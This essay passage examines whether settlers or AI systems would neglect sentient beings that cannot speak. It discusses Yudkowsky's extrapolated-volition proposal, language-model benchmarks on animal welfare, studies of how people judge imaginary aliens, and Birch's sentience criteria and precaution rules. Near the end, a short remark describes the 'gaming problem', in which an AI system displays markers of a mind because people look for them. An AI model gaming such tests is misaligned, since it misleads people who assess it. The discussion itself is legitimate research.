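The comparison is limited because the people of the Americas had languages, which the Spaniards could have learned or found interpreters for, as they sometimes did. The *Requerimiento* was also a legal cover for conquest, not an honest attempt to find out who had a mind or a claim. It shows how a procedure based on speech can excuse harm, but it is weak evidence about what well-meaning settlers would do.

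Las Casas and other critics could also talk with the victims and report in Spain what they said, but an advocate for a species without language would have to argue from its behavior and body alone.

### One rule on every world

Human societies make different mistakes about animals. People in one country eat animals that people in another keep as companions or regard as sacred, so travelers can see that other arrangements are possible. An expanding civilization might instead send the same software to every world, which would repeat the same mistakes on all of them.

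Suppose ten groups of settlers, each on a different world, independently develop their own rules, and each has a 10% chance of recognizing a certain kind of silent being. The chance that at least one group recognizes it is about 65%, and that group could tell the others. If all ten groups use copies of one rule, the chance is only 10%, because a rule that fails on one world fails on all of them.

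Copying also makes a faulty rule easy to correct, because one update could repair it on every world once it arrived. A copied rule is therefore most dangerous when nobody has a reason to send the update. Silent beings are the most likely to suffer in that case, since they would not report the fault.

### Bargains and extrapolated wishes

When groups divide land or resources, each agrees because it gains something or avoids trouble. A being that cannot make an offer, a threat or a promise gives the others no such reason to accommodate it. This problem for contractualist theory would also arise in practice if two civilizations negotiated a border. Neither would give up anything for the silent animals in an ocean between them unless it already cared about them.

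The same reasoning can enter a plan that aims to be fair. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, and it would act only where those wishes agreed.

Working out such a wish is called extrapolation. For example, a friend asks you for orange juice, but the refrigerator contains only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because she would have asked for it if she had known what you know.

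Yudkowsky's proposal starts from the wishes of all living human beings. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on a website that explained ideas about AI, gives his reasons for not including other mammals:

- People could be wrong to think that mammals matter. If mammals do matter, people would realize it under extrapolation, and the AI would act on that.
- The extrapolated wishes of animals might be strange or horrible. They might want to become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals.
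- People who care about animals can spend their own share of influence on protecting them, which seems fairer to people who do not care.

The page adds that mammals are not sponsoring the project and will not get angry if it leaves them out. It gives a similar reason for excluding intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, which is that "they aren't here to protest and withdraw political support".

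This explains why the builders could leave these beings out without trouble, but it is no reason to think their interests count for less. Yudkowsky does include young children and uncontacted tribes, who could not protest either. He gives several reasons, including that they will live in the future that the AI shapes and that their relatives might otherwise take offense. The first reason also applies to a living pig. A commenter on the page points out that giving powerful people more weight than others would make more sense if the aim is to prevent conflict, though silent beings would gain nothing from that.

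Yudkowsky's better reply is that human wishes might be enough to protect animals. Once a superintelligence could supply whatever people wanted, few would gain much from hurting animals, so a small minority that strongly objected could prevail. Extrapolated people would also know about every silent being the AI had discovered, so the outcome would depend on whether they cared. The critique *Position* (2026) observes that the proposal's standard of correctness is still what humanity would want. If extrapolated humanity were content to ignore a silent species, the AI would have no reason to do otherwise.

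### Moret's revision

Moret proposes extrapolating the wishes of all sentient beings instead of only humanity's. He compares Yudkowsky's plan with two narrower versions, one that extrapolates only the wishes of men and another only those of the chief executive whose company builds the AI. The men or the executive might care about everyone else, but Moret argues that nobody should have to depend on that. He thinks depending on humanity would be even riskier for animals, given how people treat them on factory farms.

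Under the revised plan, the AI would include any being with more than a negligible chance of being sentient, whether or not it could talk. The AI would build a detailed model of each mind and work out what the modeled being would want if it knew more and had longer to think. A squirrel would go on living as before while the AI studied the model. Yudkowsky's plan already requires such models for people, and Moret argues that simpler minds should be no harder to model.

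Future beings would join when they came into existence. Moret rejects the alternative of counting every being that the AI expects to exist after it acts, because the AI could then create vast numbers of simple, easily pleased minds whose wishes would outweigh everyone else's.

One worry is that ants greatly outnumber people. In an online discussion, Moret replies that an ant's extrapolated wishes would differ from its present ones, and that the AI would look for ways to satisfy many kinds of wishes together. This is not very reassuring, because nobody knows what an ant would want after years of reflection. It is easier to say what would be bad for an ant now, if ants can feel. An AI that weighed beings' present interests, as Scanlon's trustee would, could protect ants from injury without guessing what they would do with the universe.

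The revision also moves the difficulty to an earlier stage, because somebody has to estimate each being's chance of sentience before the AI includes it. If the estimate relies on likeness to animals on Earth, a silent hive could be given a negligible chance and never be modeled. Moret argues for taking the revised plan seriously but accepts that other considerations might outweigh the case for it.

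### What language models learn about animals

Nobody has built an AI that extrapolates anyone's wishes. Today's language models learn from human writing, and developers then reward the answers preferred by people or by programs trained to imitate people's judgments. Animals don't write the text or rate the answers, so their interests can influence training only through people who care about them. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports an argument by Tse and colleagues that the standard training methods fail to register animals at all.

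*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for the durability of buffalo-hide boots. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur more often than for meat (49% and 28%), which matches common Western attitudes.

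These answers suggest that the models lack concern more than understanding, though someone who sees nothing wrong with leather boots will not consider the answers mistakes. Models from different companies also gave similar verdicts on different animals, so asking several models may provide fewer independent checks than it appears to.

Jotautaitė and colleagues also compared seven models with people. The models' answers to a questionnaire showed less prejudice against animals than people's did, but the models were more likely to choose to save one human being from a sinking boat instead of many dogs or pigs, even a hundred. When the choice was between a human being and a chimpanzee with equal mental abilities, people favored the human being, while the models showed no preference. When the chimpanzee had greater mental abilities, five of the seven models chose to save it.

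One possible explanation is that models give more weight to mental ability than to species. A system that ranked lives by mental ability, and judged that ability by conversation, would place a silent being near the bottom even if the being could suffer intensely. The experiments did not test whether models judge mental ability by conversation.

A model's statements about animals may not match its actions. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to book outings for customers who never mentioned animal welfare. For a customer who wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, the options included a bullfight, a flamenco show and a tour of the cathedral roof. Across 13 such scenarios, an agent choosing at random would have avoided harming animals 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, did so 64.7% of the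 time, and GPT-5.5 only 19%.

These scores may make the models look worse than they are. Brazilek and colleagues deliberately made a harmful option the closest match to each request, and they did not test human travel agents, who might also have booked the bullfight. The models' choices also varied widely between scenarios, and this variation is more informative about neglect. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but camel rides in Morocco only 2% and a marine park in Orlando only 1%.

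Brazilek and colleagues estimated what share of the public discussion of each activity, in searches, news and Wikipedia, concerned the animals' welfare. Models were more likely to avoid activities for which this share was larger (a correlation of 0.58). The total amount of discussion about welfare predicted avoidance less well. With only 13 scenarios, this is suggestive at best, but we would expect it if models protect animals to the extent that people write about their suffering. If they do, they may fail to protect an undiscovered species, because no one has written about its suffering.

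Training for helpfulness may weaken any concern a model has for animals. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a small model, already trained on documents favorable to animals, that scored 60% on a test of moral reasoning about them. Its score fell to 36% after further training on general questions and answers, but rose to 65% when the further training used computer code instead. Seawell and colleagues suggest that the instructions given to people who rate answers do not cover compassion for animals, and that users seldom ask for it. They did not test this explanation, and larger commercial models may respond differently.

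Another test, Inspect Evals' *MORU*, covers moral reasoning under uncertainty, and about half of its questions concern alien organisms that a researcher has discovered in the ocean beneath Europa's ice. In one, the chief geologist wants to drill faster before the weather changes, although this would probably kill any organisms near the drill. In another, scientists disagree about whether the organisms' chemical signals amount to pain.

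In February 2026 the five models in the published results nearly always suggested less harmful alternatives where these existed, scoring at least 93%. They did much worse at treating an unfamiliar being with caution in case it was sentient, scoring from 36% to 59%. *moru a benchmark for generalized moral compassion*, by CaML, the research group behind the test, describes this as one of several weaknesses that the models seem to share. The results are only a rough guide to how an AI would treat aliens, because the scores also cover questions about digital minds and two language models graded the answers, including one of the five being tested.

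### How people judge imaginary aliens

An AI that learned to imitate people would also inherit their judgments about unfamiliar beings. *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments* (Mazor, Risoli and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on these judgments with 652 English-speaking adults. Participants read about pairs of imaginary alien species that differed in only one or two features. They then learned that a fire had trapped a group of each species and that scientists could save only one group. They chose which group to save and rated how conscious each species was.

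The group with the feature always had ten members. The other group grew by one alien for the next participant whenever someone saved the ten, and shrank by one whenever someone abandoned them. After enough people had chosen, its size hovered around the point where the two groups seemed equally worth saving. The table gives the averages from the second experiment, which had 212 participants.

| Feature | Aliens without it judged equal to 10 with it |
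|---|---|
| Can tell very similar objects apart, such as two shades of red | 16.2 |
| Can link a flash of light to a treat that comes a second later | 14.6 |
| Rubs off dirt that it sees on its forehead in a mirror | 12.6 |
| Has DNA made of the same building blocks as ours | 12.2 |
| Has eyes side by side, not one above the other | 11.1 |
| Has red blood, not yellow | 10.9 |
| Has two limbs, not five | 10.1 |
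| Hides when caught stealing | 9.7 |

A third experiment, with 390 people, had similar results. Only hiding and the number of limbs made no reliable difference to whom people saved.

Participants gave the most weight to signs of visual awareness. They considered self-recognition in a mirror a strong sign of consciousness, but in the rescue they gave it less weight than the ability to tell two shades of red apart. This is encouraging for beings that can perceive but have little sense of self.

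People also favored aliens whose biology resembled ours. By the figures in the table, they valued an alien with unfamiliar DNA at about four-fifths of one with DNA like ours. They may have taken familiar DNA as a sign of consciousness, since those who saved the humanlike aliens also tended to rate them as more conscious. Another experiment tested this idea with blood color. Most of its 502 participants saved the largest group, 11 green-blooded aliens, but of the 57 who chose one of the two smaller groups, 52 saved the red-blooded aliens and 5 the yellow-blooded ones. Telling people that all the species were equally conscious did not measurably reduce the preference for red blood. If settlers shared such a preference, it would put life with a different chemistry at a disadvantage.

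Mazor and colleagues did not vary whether the aliens could speak. The closest thing to speech was a squeak that both species in one pair learned to make when they saw a picture of a flower. The results show that people will give weight to silent aliens on other evidence, but not how much more they would give to aliens that talk. Participants also did not have to gather the evidence themselves, because scientists in the story had already spent months studying the aliens.

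*Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) lists complex language among the advanced mental capacities that might explain why people value human beings more than animals. In six studies with 2,217 participants, most people put human beings first even when the animals had equal or greater mental capacities, although they gave more weight to more capable individuals. The studies grouped language with planning, judgment and complex emotions, so its separate effect is unknown. A direct test would compare how much people value two species that show the same signs of feeling, only one of which can talk.

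### Reasons to expect less neglect

A capable AI might learn what a being wants without being told, by watching what the being approaches and avoids, studying how its body responds to injury, and offering it choices. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) argues that an agent's values can be inferred from its behavior across many situations, and warns that some agents may be unable to describe their experience accurately. An AI could also be far more patient than a human biologist, observing a slow creature for a thousand years or comparing thousands of colonies to see whether each colony acts as a unit.

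This answers the worry that an AI could not find out about silent beings, but it does not show that the AI would try to. In the travel experiment, Brazilek and colleagues also had the models work for an imaginary company that said it favored outings good for "the people, animals, and places" involved. The models then avoided harmful outings 17 to 77 percentage points more often. They could already tell which outings harmed animals, but mostly did not act on that knowledge until their instructions mentioned animals.

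The same result supports the more hopeful argument that an AI's values could rest on sentience from the start. A few words about a company's values changed what the models did, and training can have a similar effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small model on about 3,000 artificial documents that presented concern for animals as part of sensible decision-making. It scored 77% on their test of reasoning about animals, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers. The concern also extended to people and to unfamiliar beings that the documents never mentioned. An AI with values like these would not need separate training for each new species.

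The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples, so developers would have to protect such values deliberately. How people write would also matter. Brazilek and Dunn (2026) found in *Assert, don't describe* that a small model became more favorable to animals after training on confident moral claims, and less so after training on hedged language or concrete description. Scientists would probably write about a newly discovered alien in that cautious, descriptive way.

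Developers face some outside pressure to consider beings that do not communicate. According to Brazilek and colleagues, the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions risks to non-human welfare. People who speak for animals can therefore make some of the complaints that animals cannot. They could do the same for aliens, but only if someone had already noticed them.

Finally, settlers might avoid all worlds with life. A civilization that wanted energy and metal could find both around lifeless planets and asteroids, and its scientists might want to keep alien life undisturbed for study. The settlers could do this without deciding which organisms had minds. If 300 of the 1,000 worlds had life, including all 100 with moral patients, avoiding those 300 would spare every moral patient from the settlers, but it would also leave unused 200 worlds that had life but no moral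 patients.

The rule would fail where settlers did not recognize something as alive, and it would not help animals already suffering from hunger or disease on the worlds the settlers left alone. It would also not cover beings that the settlers brought or made. Moret points out that a civilization might spread wild animals to new planets because it found nature beautiful, contaminate planets with microbes that evolved into sentient creatures, or run simulations detailed enough to contain minds. Any of these could put silent moral patients on a world that had none before.

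## What could take the place of speech as a test?

Settlers who wanted to find silent moral patients would need signs of sentience that don't depend on speech. Animal welfare scientists call such signs markers, and they include tending a wound and some kinds of learning. The pain scales that nurses use for newborns work in a similar way, but newborns, unlike crabs, belong to a species whose adults can describe pain.

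For the British government, a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch reviewed the evidence that cephalopods and decapods can feel, drawing on more than 300 studies (Birch, Burn and colleagues, 2021, *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*). Cephalopods include octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses, and decapods include crabs, lobsters, crayfish and shrimps. Scientists attribute feelings to other mammals partly because their brains resemble ours. The brains of cephalopods and decapods are less familiar, because their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago. Birch and colleagues did not treat this as evidence against feeling. Different structures can serve the same function, as when octopuses see with eyes built differently from ours.

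### Eight criteria

An influential list of criteria from 1991 counted an animal's response to injury as evidence of pain if it resembled a human response. Birch and colleagues thought this was too easy to satisfy. Someone who touches a hot stove starts to pull her hand away before she feels any pain, so the movement is only a reflex. An octopus's arm pulls away from a pinch even after researchers have cut it off. The team therefore looked for behavior that seems to require an animal to bring information together in one place, and for the nerves and brain regions that would make this possible. They used eight criteria:

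1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to damage or the threat of it.
2. It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect its nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anti-anxiety drugs or its own body chemistry change how it responds to harm. For example, crayfish stressed by electric fields avoid the bright parts of a maze, but explore them again after receiving an anti-anxiety drug.
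5. It trades off harm against reward.
6. It protects the particular part of its body that hurts. Crabs with an irritant in one claw rub it with the other claw and walk mostly on the uninjured one.
7. It learns to connect harm with something neutral, such as a place, or learns new ways to avoid harm.
8. It values painkillers when it is injured, for example by choosing a place where it can get them.

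For each group of animals, the team judged how confident they could be that it met each criterion. They then counted the criteria for which their confidence was high or very high. The table shows some of the results.

| Animals | Criteria met | Evidence of sentience |
|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Squid and cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and close relatives | 3 | Substantial |
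| Lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Some |
| Nautiluses and penaeid shrimps | 1 | Unknown |

The low scores reflect a lack of research. Hardly anyone has studied nautiluses or penaeid shrimps for signs of sentience, and the team never had high confidence that a group failed a criterion. They stressed that low confidence meant thin or poor evidence, not that sentience was unlikely. Laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish would not convincingly meet any.

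The count is only a rule of thumb, because some criteria matter more than others. Birch and colleagues considered it especially good evidence if an animal values painkillers. Nociceptors are weak evidence by themselves, since an animal could detect damage without feeling anything.

### A hermit crab's trade-off

Someone carrying a hot dish may drop it at once if it is cheap, but hold on until she reaches a table if it is expensive. She weighs the pain against the loss of the dish. If an animal makes similar choices, it may be weighing something like pain too.

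Hermit crabs live in shells that other animals have left behind, and they prefer some kinds to others. Appel and Elwood, at Queen's University Belfast, gave crabs electric shocks inside their shells. On average, crabs left a preferred kind of shell at 17.7 volts and a less preferred kind at 15.0 volts. They seemed to tolerate stronger shocks to keep a better shell.

Birch and colleagues had several doubts about this result. The difference was barely statistically significant, and would not have been significant under the more usual test, which allows for a difference in either direction. The two kinds of shell also have different shapes, so the wires may have touched the crab more closely in the less popular shells and given it a stronger shock.

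A later experiment avoided the problem of shape by changing the smell of the water. Crabs that could smell a predator were more likely to stay in their shells, even at 25 volts. But a strong smell of mussels, a possible food, had the same effect, and a stronger predator smell did not make the crabs tolerate stronger shocks.

The main rival explanation is that one stimulus damps the response to another, without the animal weighing the two. For example, the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* tolerates threats better when it is hungry, but possibly only because hunger makes it worse at detecting them. To test this explanation in crabs, researchers could offer them several rewards and expose them to several kinds of harm. If the crabs' choices fitted a single ranking of all these rewards and harms, separate damped reflexes would be an unlikely cause. Birch and colleagues had only medium confidence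 that hermit crabs make real trade-offs, so this criterion is not among the three in the table.

Even real trade-offs might not require feeling. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, point out that a chess program weighs the loss of a bishop against better control of the board. People also make complicated adjustments to keep their balance, mostly without being aware of them. A trade-off is therefore better evidence of feeling when the animal also guards its wounds and seeks out painkillers.

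### From markers to law

Birch and colleagues recommended that British welfare law cover all cephalopods and decapods, including little-studied species. Lawmakers already treat all mammals this way, although much of the evidence comes from laboratory rats. LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) reports that the government then extended a bill on animal sentience to both groups. Under the *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, an "animal" is any vertebrate other than a human, any cephalopod or any decapod, and ministers can add other invertebrates.

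In *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, Jowitt (2022) calls the Act's name misleading because the Act covers a fixed list of animals, not every sentient one. Its protection is also indirect. According to the FAO, the UN's food agency, a committee may report on whether the government has properly considered how a policy could harm animals' welfare, and a minister must respond. The review had recommended a ban on boiling unstunned decapods alive when a more humane method is available, but the Act does not include one. In *UK's animal welfare law not expected to have impact on shellfish*, SeafoodSource told the industry to expect little change.

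In April 2024 another group of scientists and philosophers issued a declaration covering a much wider range of animals. It had 40 initial signatories (Fenton, 2024, *The NY Declaration on Animal Consciousness*). *The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness* (New York University, 2024) affirms that there is strong support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects. It adds that ignoring such a possibility in decisions that affect the animal is irresponsible.

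The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau argues that the signatories overstated both the evidence and the agreement among experts (*Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, The Transmitter). His main example is blindsight, a condition in which people report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can still avoid obstacles there and learn to react to threats. Flexible behavior can therefore occur without experience, at least for some tasks.

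This is a good reason not to treat any one marker as proof. It is a weaker objection to the claim that consciousness is a realistic possibility, because that claim does not require proof. Lau's example also depends on speech. Scientists rely on people with blindsight to report that they lack the experience of seeing, but a fish cannot report whether its behavior is like blindsight or ordinary sight.

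### Sentience candidates

Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, proposes a way to make decisions while experts disagree. A being is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if that evidence is rich enough for people to identify what might harm the being and design precautions. Birch counts all adult vertebrates, adult insects, octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and most decapods as candidates. Spiders, snails, insect larvae and nematode worms are "investigation priorities", meaning that further research could plausibly make them candidates.

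Being a candidate obliges people to consider precautions in proportion to the risk, but it does not guarantee any particular protection. Birch suggests that panels of citizens ask whether a precaution is acceptable in principle, whether it does enough, whether it goes further than reasonably necessary, and whether it is consistent with how people treat similar cases.

In a 2026 commentary, the philosopher Farhan Lakhany argues that Birch's proposal cannot both guide decisions and stay neutral between theories of consciousness. Some theorists hold that every living thing is conscious, so they would consider the evidence Birch demands irrelevant. By demanding it, Birch takes sides against them. If he dropped the demand, bacteria would be candidates too, and the label would no longer help anyone decide what to do.

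Birch probably has to accept that he takes sides, but his second condition gives him a practical reason to do so. If someone believes that a bacterium feels something but has no idea what feels bad to it, they can't design a precaution.

Other critics worry that the proposal protects animals too little. The legal scholar John Adenitire argues that searching for principles everyone can accept may produce only a minimal standard. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong expect panels of citizens to favor human interests and established customs. They imagine giving the same evidence and principles to a visitor from space, who might not put humans first.

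### Which markers would work on another world?

The criteria about nociceptors, brain regions and the nerves between them would fail first, because an alien might have no neurons. Scientists could still ask more generally whether something in the alien detects damage and passes the information to a place where it affects everything the alien does. To answer that, they would need to understand an unfamiliar body well.

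Testing with painkillers would also be a problem, because a drug that works on octopuses might do nothing in an alien with a different chemistry, or might poison it. A more useful test would be whether injured aliens look for some substance in their own environment and react less to their wounds after taking it.

Tests of trade-offs and flexible learning are easier to apply to unfamiliar beings because they depend on what a being does rather than what it is made of. If a creature under Europa's ice crossed harmfully hot water for rich food but not for poor food, the result would mean much the same as it does for a crab. Researchers would first have to find out what harms or rewards that creature.

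Even these markers depend on an observer being able to see an individual act at a familiar speed. Some of the best evidence from learning comes from an individual connecting two events separated by a short gap. For a very slow being, the right gap might be a month, and an experiment with a one-second gap would find nothing.

With groups, it is also hard to decide what to test. Birch and colleagues compare how a hermit crab chooses a shell to how a swarm of bees chooses a nest site. If flexible choice is evidence of sentience in the crab, it seems to be some evidence of sentience in the swarm too. Researchers studying an unfamiliar hive would need to test the hive and its members separately.

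The public might also not accept trade-offs as evidence of consciousness. In Mazor and colleagues' first experiment about imaginary aliens, one species put up with uncomfortable cold to get sweeter berries and looked away from angry faces when in a bad mood. The 50 participants rated it only slightly more conscious than a species that did neither, and the difference was not reliable after correcting for the number of comparisons. Planning for the future raised the ratings more clearly.

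The settlers would also have low confidence at first on nearly every criterion for aliens, as with nautiluses, because nobody had studied them. A law that protected only animals with five confirmed markers would exclude all the aliens, just as a language test would. The settlers would need a rule for acting before the evidence was complete.

### How likely is likely enough?

Let p be the probability that a being is sentient. Let H be the harm that protecting it would prevent if it is sentient, and let C be the cost of protecting it. A simple rule is to protect the being when:

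p × H > C

Dividing both sides by H gives p > C/H. The threshold is 1% if the harm is 100 times the cost, and 50% if the harm is only twice the cost.

Birch's book opens with the case of Kate Bainbridge, who at 26 developed an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord that left her unresponsive for about five months. Her doctors presumed she was unconscious. After she recovered, she used a keyboard to describe how frightening her treatment had been and how she had tried to hold her breath to escape the pain. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that even a small chance that she was conscious would have justified sedating her, because she stood to suffer so much and sedation would have had few drawbacks.

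They distinguish this reasoning from a stricter kind of precaution. Paying 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is a good bargain, because the expected loss is 10. Paying 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500 requires the stricter kind, because the expected loss is only 5. The rule above supports only the first payment. Ng (2017), in *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization*, argues that precaution needs no other basis, and that people should be more cautious when the benefits of caution are large compared with its costs.

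Silence will seldom bring the probability of sentience below 1%. Suppose settlers think a creature has a 10% chance of being sentient, then find that it does not speak. By the calculation in the first section, the probability falls below 1% only if a sentient being of that kind would have had at least a 91% chance of speaking to them in a way they could understand, and nobody could be that sure about an unfamiliar animal.

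Birch also argues that wrongly denying sentience tends to do more harm than wrongly attributing it. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong answer that this depends on the case. They imagine a runaway trolley that will either kill your neighbor or destroy a colony of ten million ants, and ask which choice is the cautious one. They also object that Birch's framework emphasizes harm at the expense of liberty. The rule does not assume that either mistake is worse, but it gives sensible answers only if C covers everything people would lose, including their freedom.

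### Does almost everything qualify?

The probability that a being is sentient is rarely zero, so a large enough H could make the rule protect almost anything. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong give the example of insects, of which there are about ten quintillion. If each has one-millionth of a person's capacity for pleasure and pain, together they have as much as ten trillion people. Even if there is only a 10% chance that this is right, their expected total is more than a hundred times that of humanity.

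The philosopher Jeff Sebo extends the argument to microbes, which are far less likely to be sentient but far more numerous, and calls the result "Pascal's bugging". Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong disagree about what to conclude. One is tempted to accept that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, while the other is more inclined to change any principle that implies this.

There is real evidence that some insects are sentient, so the size of their possible interests is a reason to take them seriously, however inconvenient that is. But nobody can say whether the chance that microbes are sentient is one in a million or one in a trillion, and the rule's result depends entirely on which number someone picks. It is reasonable to require some positive evidence of sentience before doing the calculation.

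This requirement could exclude a moral patient whose markers nobody knows how to detect. *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals* proposes a more modest duty, that a decent person should at least be attentive and cautious toward animals whose sentience is uncertain. Settlers could give alien microbes the same attention with little effort, for example by keeping samples and records.

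Contrary to the objection, protection can also come in degrees. Since the threshold depends on how burdensome a precaution is, a being with a 2% chance of sentience may qualify for a minor precaution but not a major one. For example, a researcher might be obliged to collect samples more gently but not to cancel the expedition.

### Delay, study and reversible settlement

Suppose settlers are considering 100 similar worlds, and five of them hold sentient beings, but nobody knows which. Settling a world is worth 1,000 units, but it also does 10,000 units of harm if the world holds sentient beings. The settlers should therefore give up a world if the chance that it holds sentient beings is above 10% (1,000 divided by 10,000). Each world has a 5% chance, so the rule favors settling if the only choices are to settle or leave.

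Now suppose the settlers can first study each world for 50 units. The study has an 80% chance of detecting any sentient beings there and never gives a false alarm. The settlers would find four of the five inhabited worlds and leave them alone. The table uses these invented figures to compare the choices.

| Choice | Gain from settling | Harm done | Cost of study | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave all 100 worlds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
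| Settle all 100 at once | 100,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Study first, then settle 96 | 96,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 81,000 |

Studying first is the best choice, even though the chance of sentience was too low to justify giving up any world without a study. But this depends on what the study can detect. If the beings were so slow that the study had only a 5% chance of noticing them, the total would fall to 47,250, and the settlers would do slightly better to skip it. They would need a different study, perhaps one that recorded the world for much longer.

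Settlers who did not want to wait could begin with a small, sealed base that they could remove if signs of sentience appeared. This would limit the harm while they gathered evidence. The step would not be completely reversible, because microbes from Earth might escape and spread.

Waiting for more research protects beings only when nobody is already harming them. It leaves the inhabitants of an untouched world as they were, but it also lets cooks go on boiling lobsters. *Rethinking animal consciousness research to prioritize well-being* criticizes the New York Declaration for not asking whether animals' well-being should have to wait for more research on consciousness. Birch likewise thinks people should reach a decision and revisit it when new evidence appears, instead of leaving the matter open indefinitely.

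### What speech is still good for

Markers can suggest that a being suffers, but they reveal much less about what it wants. A nurse watching Kate Bainbridge's face might have noticed pain, but she could not have learned from it that her patient was wondering why she did not eat. Nobody had told Bainbridge about the feeding tube, which would have been easy to explain.

An alien that could talk might explain that it minds losing sight of its sun more than being injured, or that a machine the settlers thought harmless terrifies its young. It could also say how it would choose between options it has never faced, which is hard to learn from experiments on trade-offs. Such details would help the settlers estimate H and help a trustee avoid protecting the alien from things it does not mind.

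Speech is the best evidence of a mind when it comes from a being that nobody built or trained to imitate us, such as an alien that had its own language before it learned ours. An AI system may display a marker of a mind because people look for it. This is the gaming problem, and Birch proposes discounting any marker it may affect.

One species' reports could also help scientists understand other species that never speak. If talking aliens described which of their reactions accompany pain, scientists could look for the same reactions in silent animals that shared their ancestry. Doctors have similarly used adults' reports to interpret newborns' responses.
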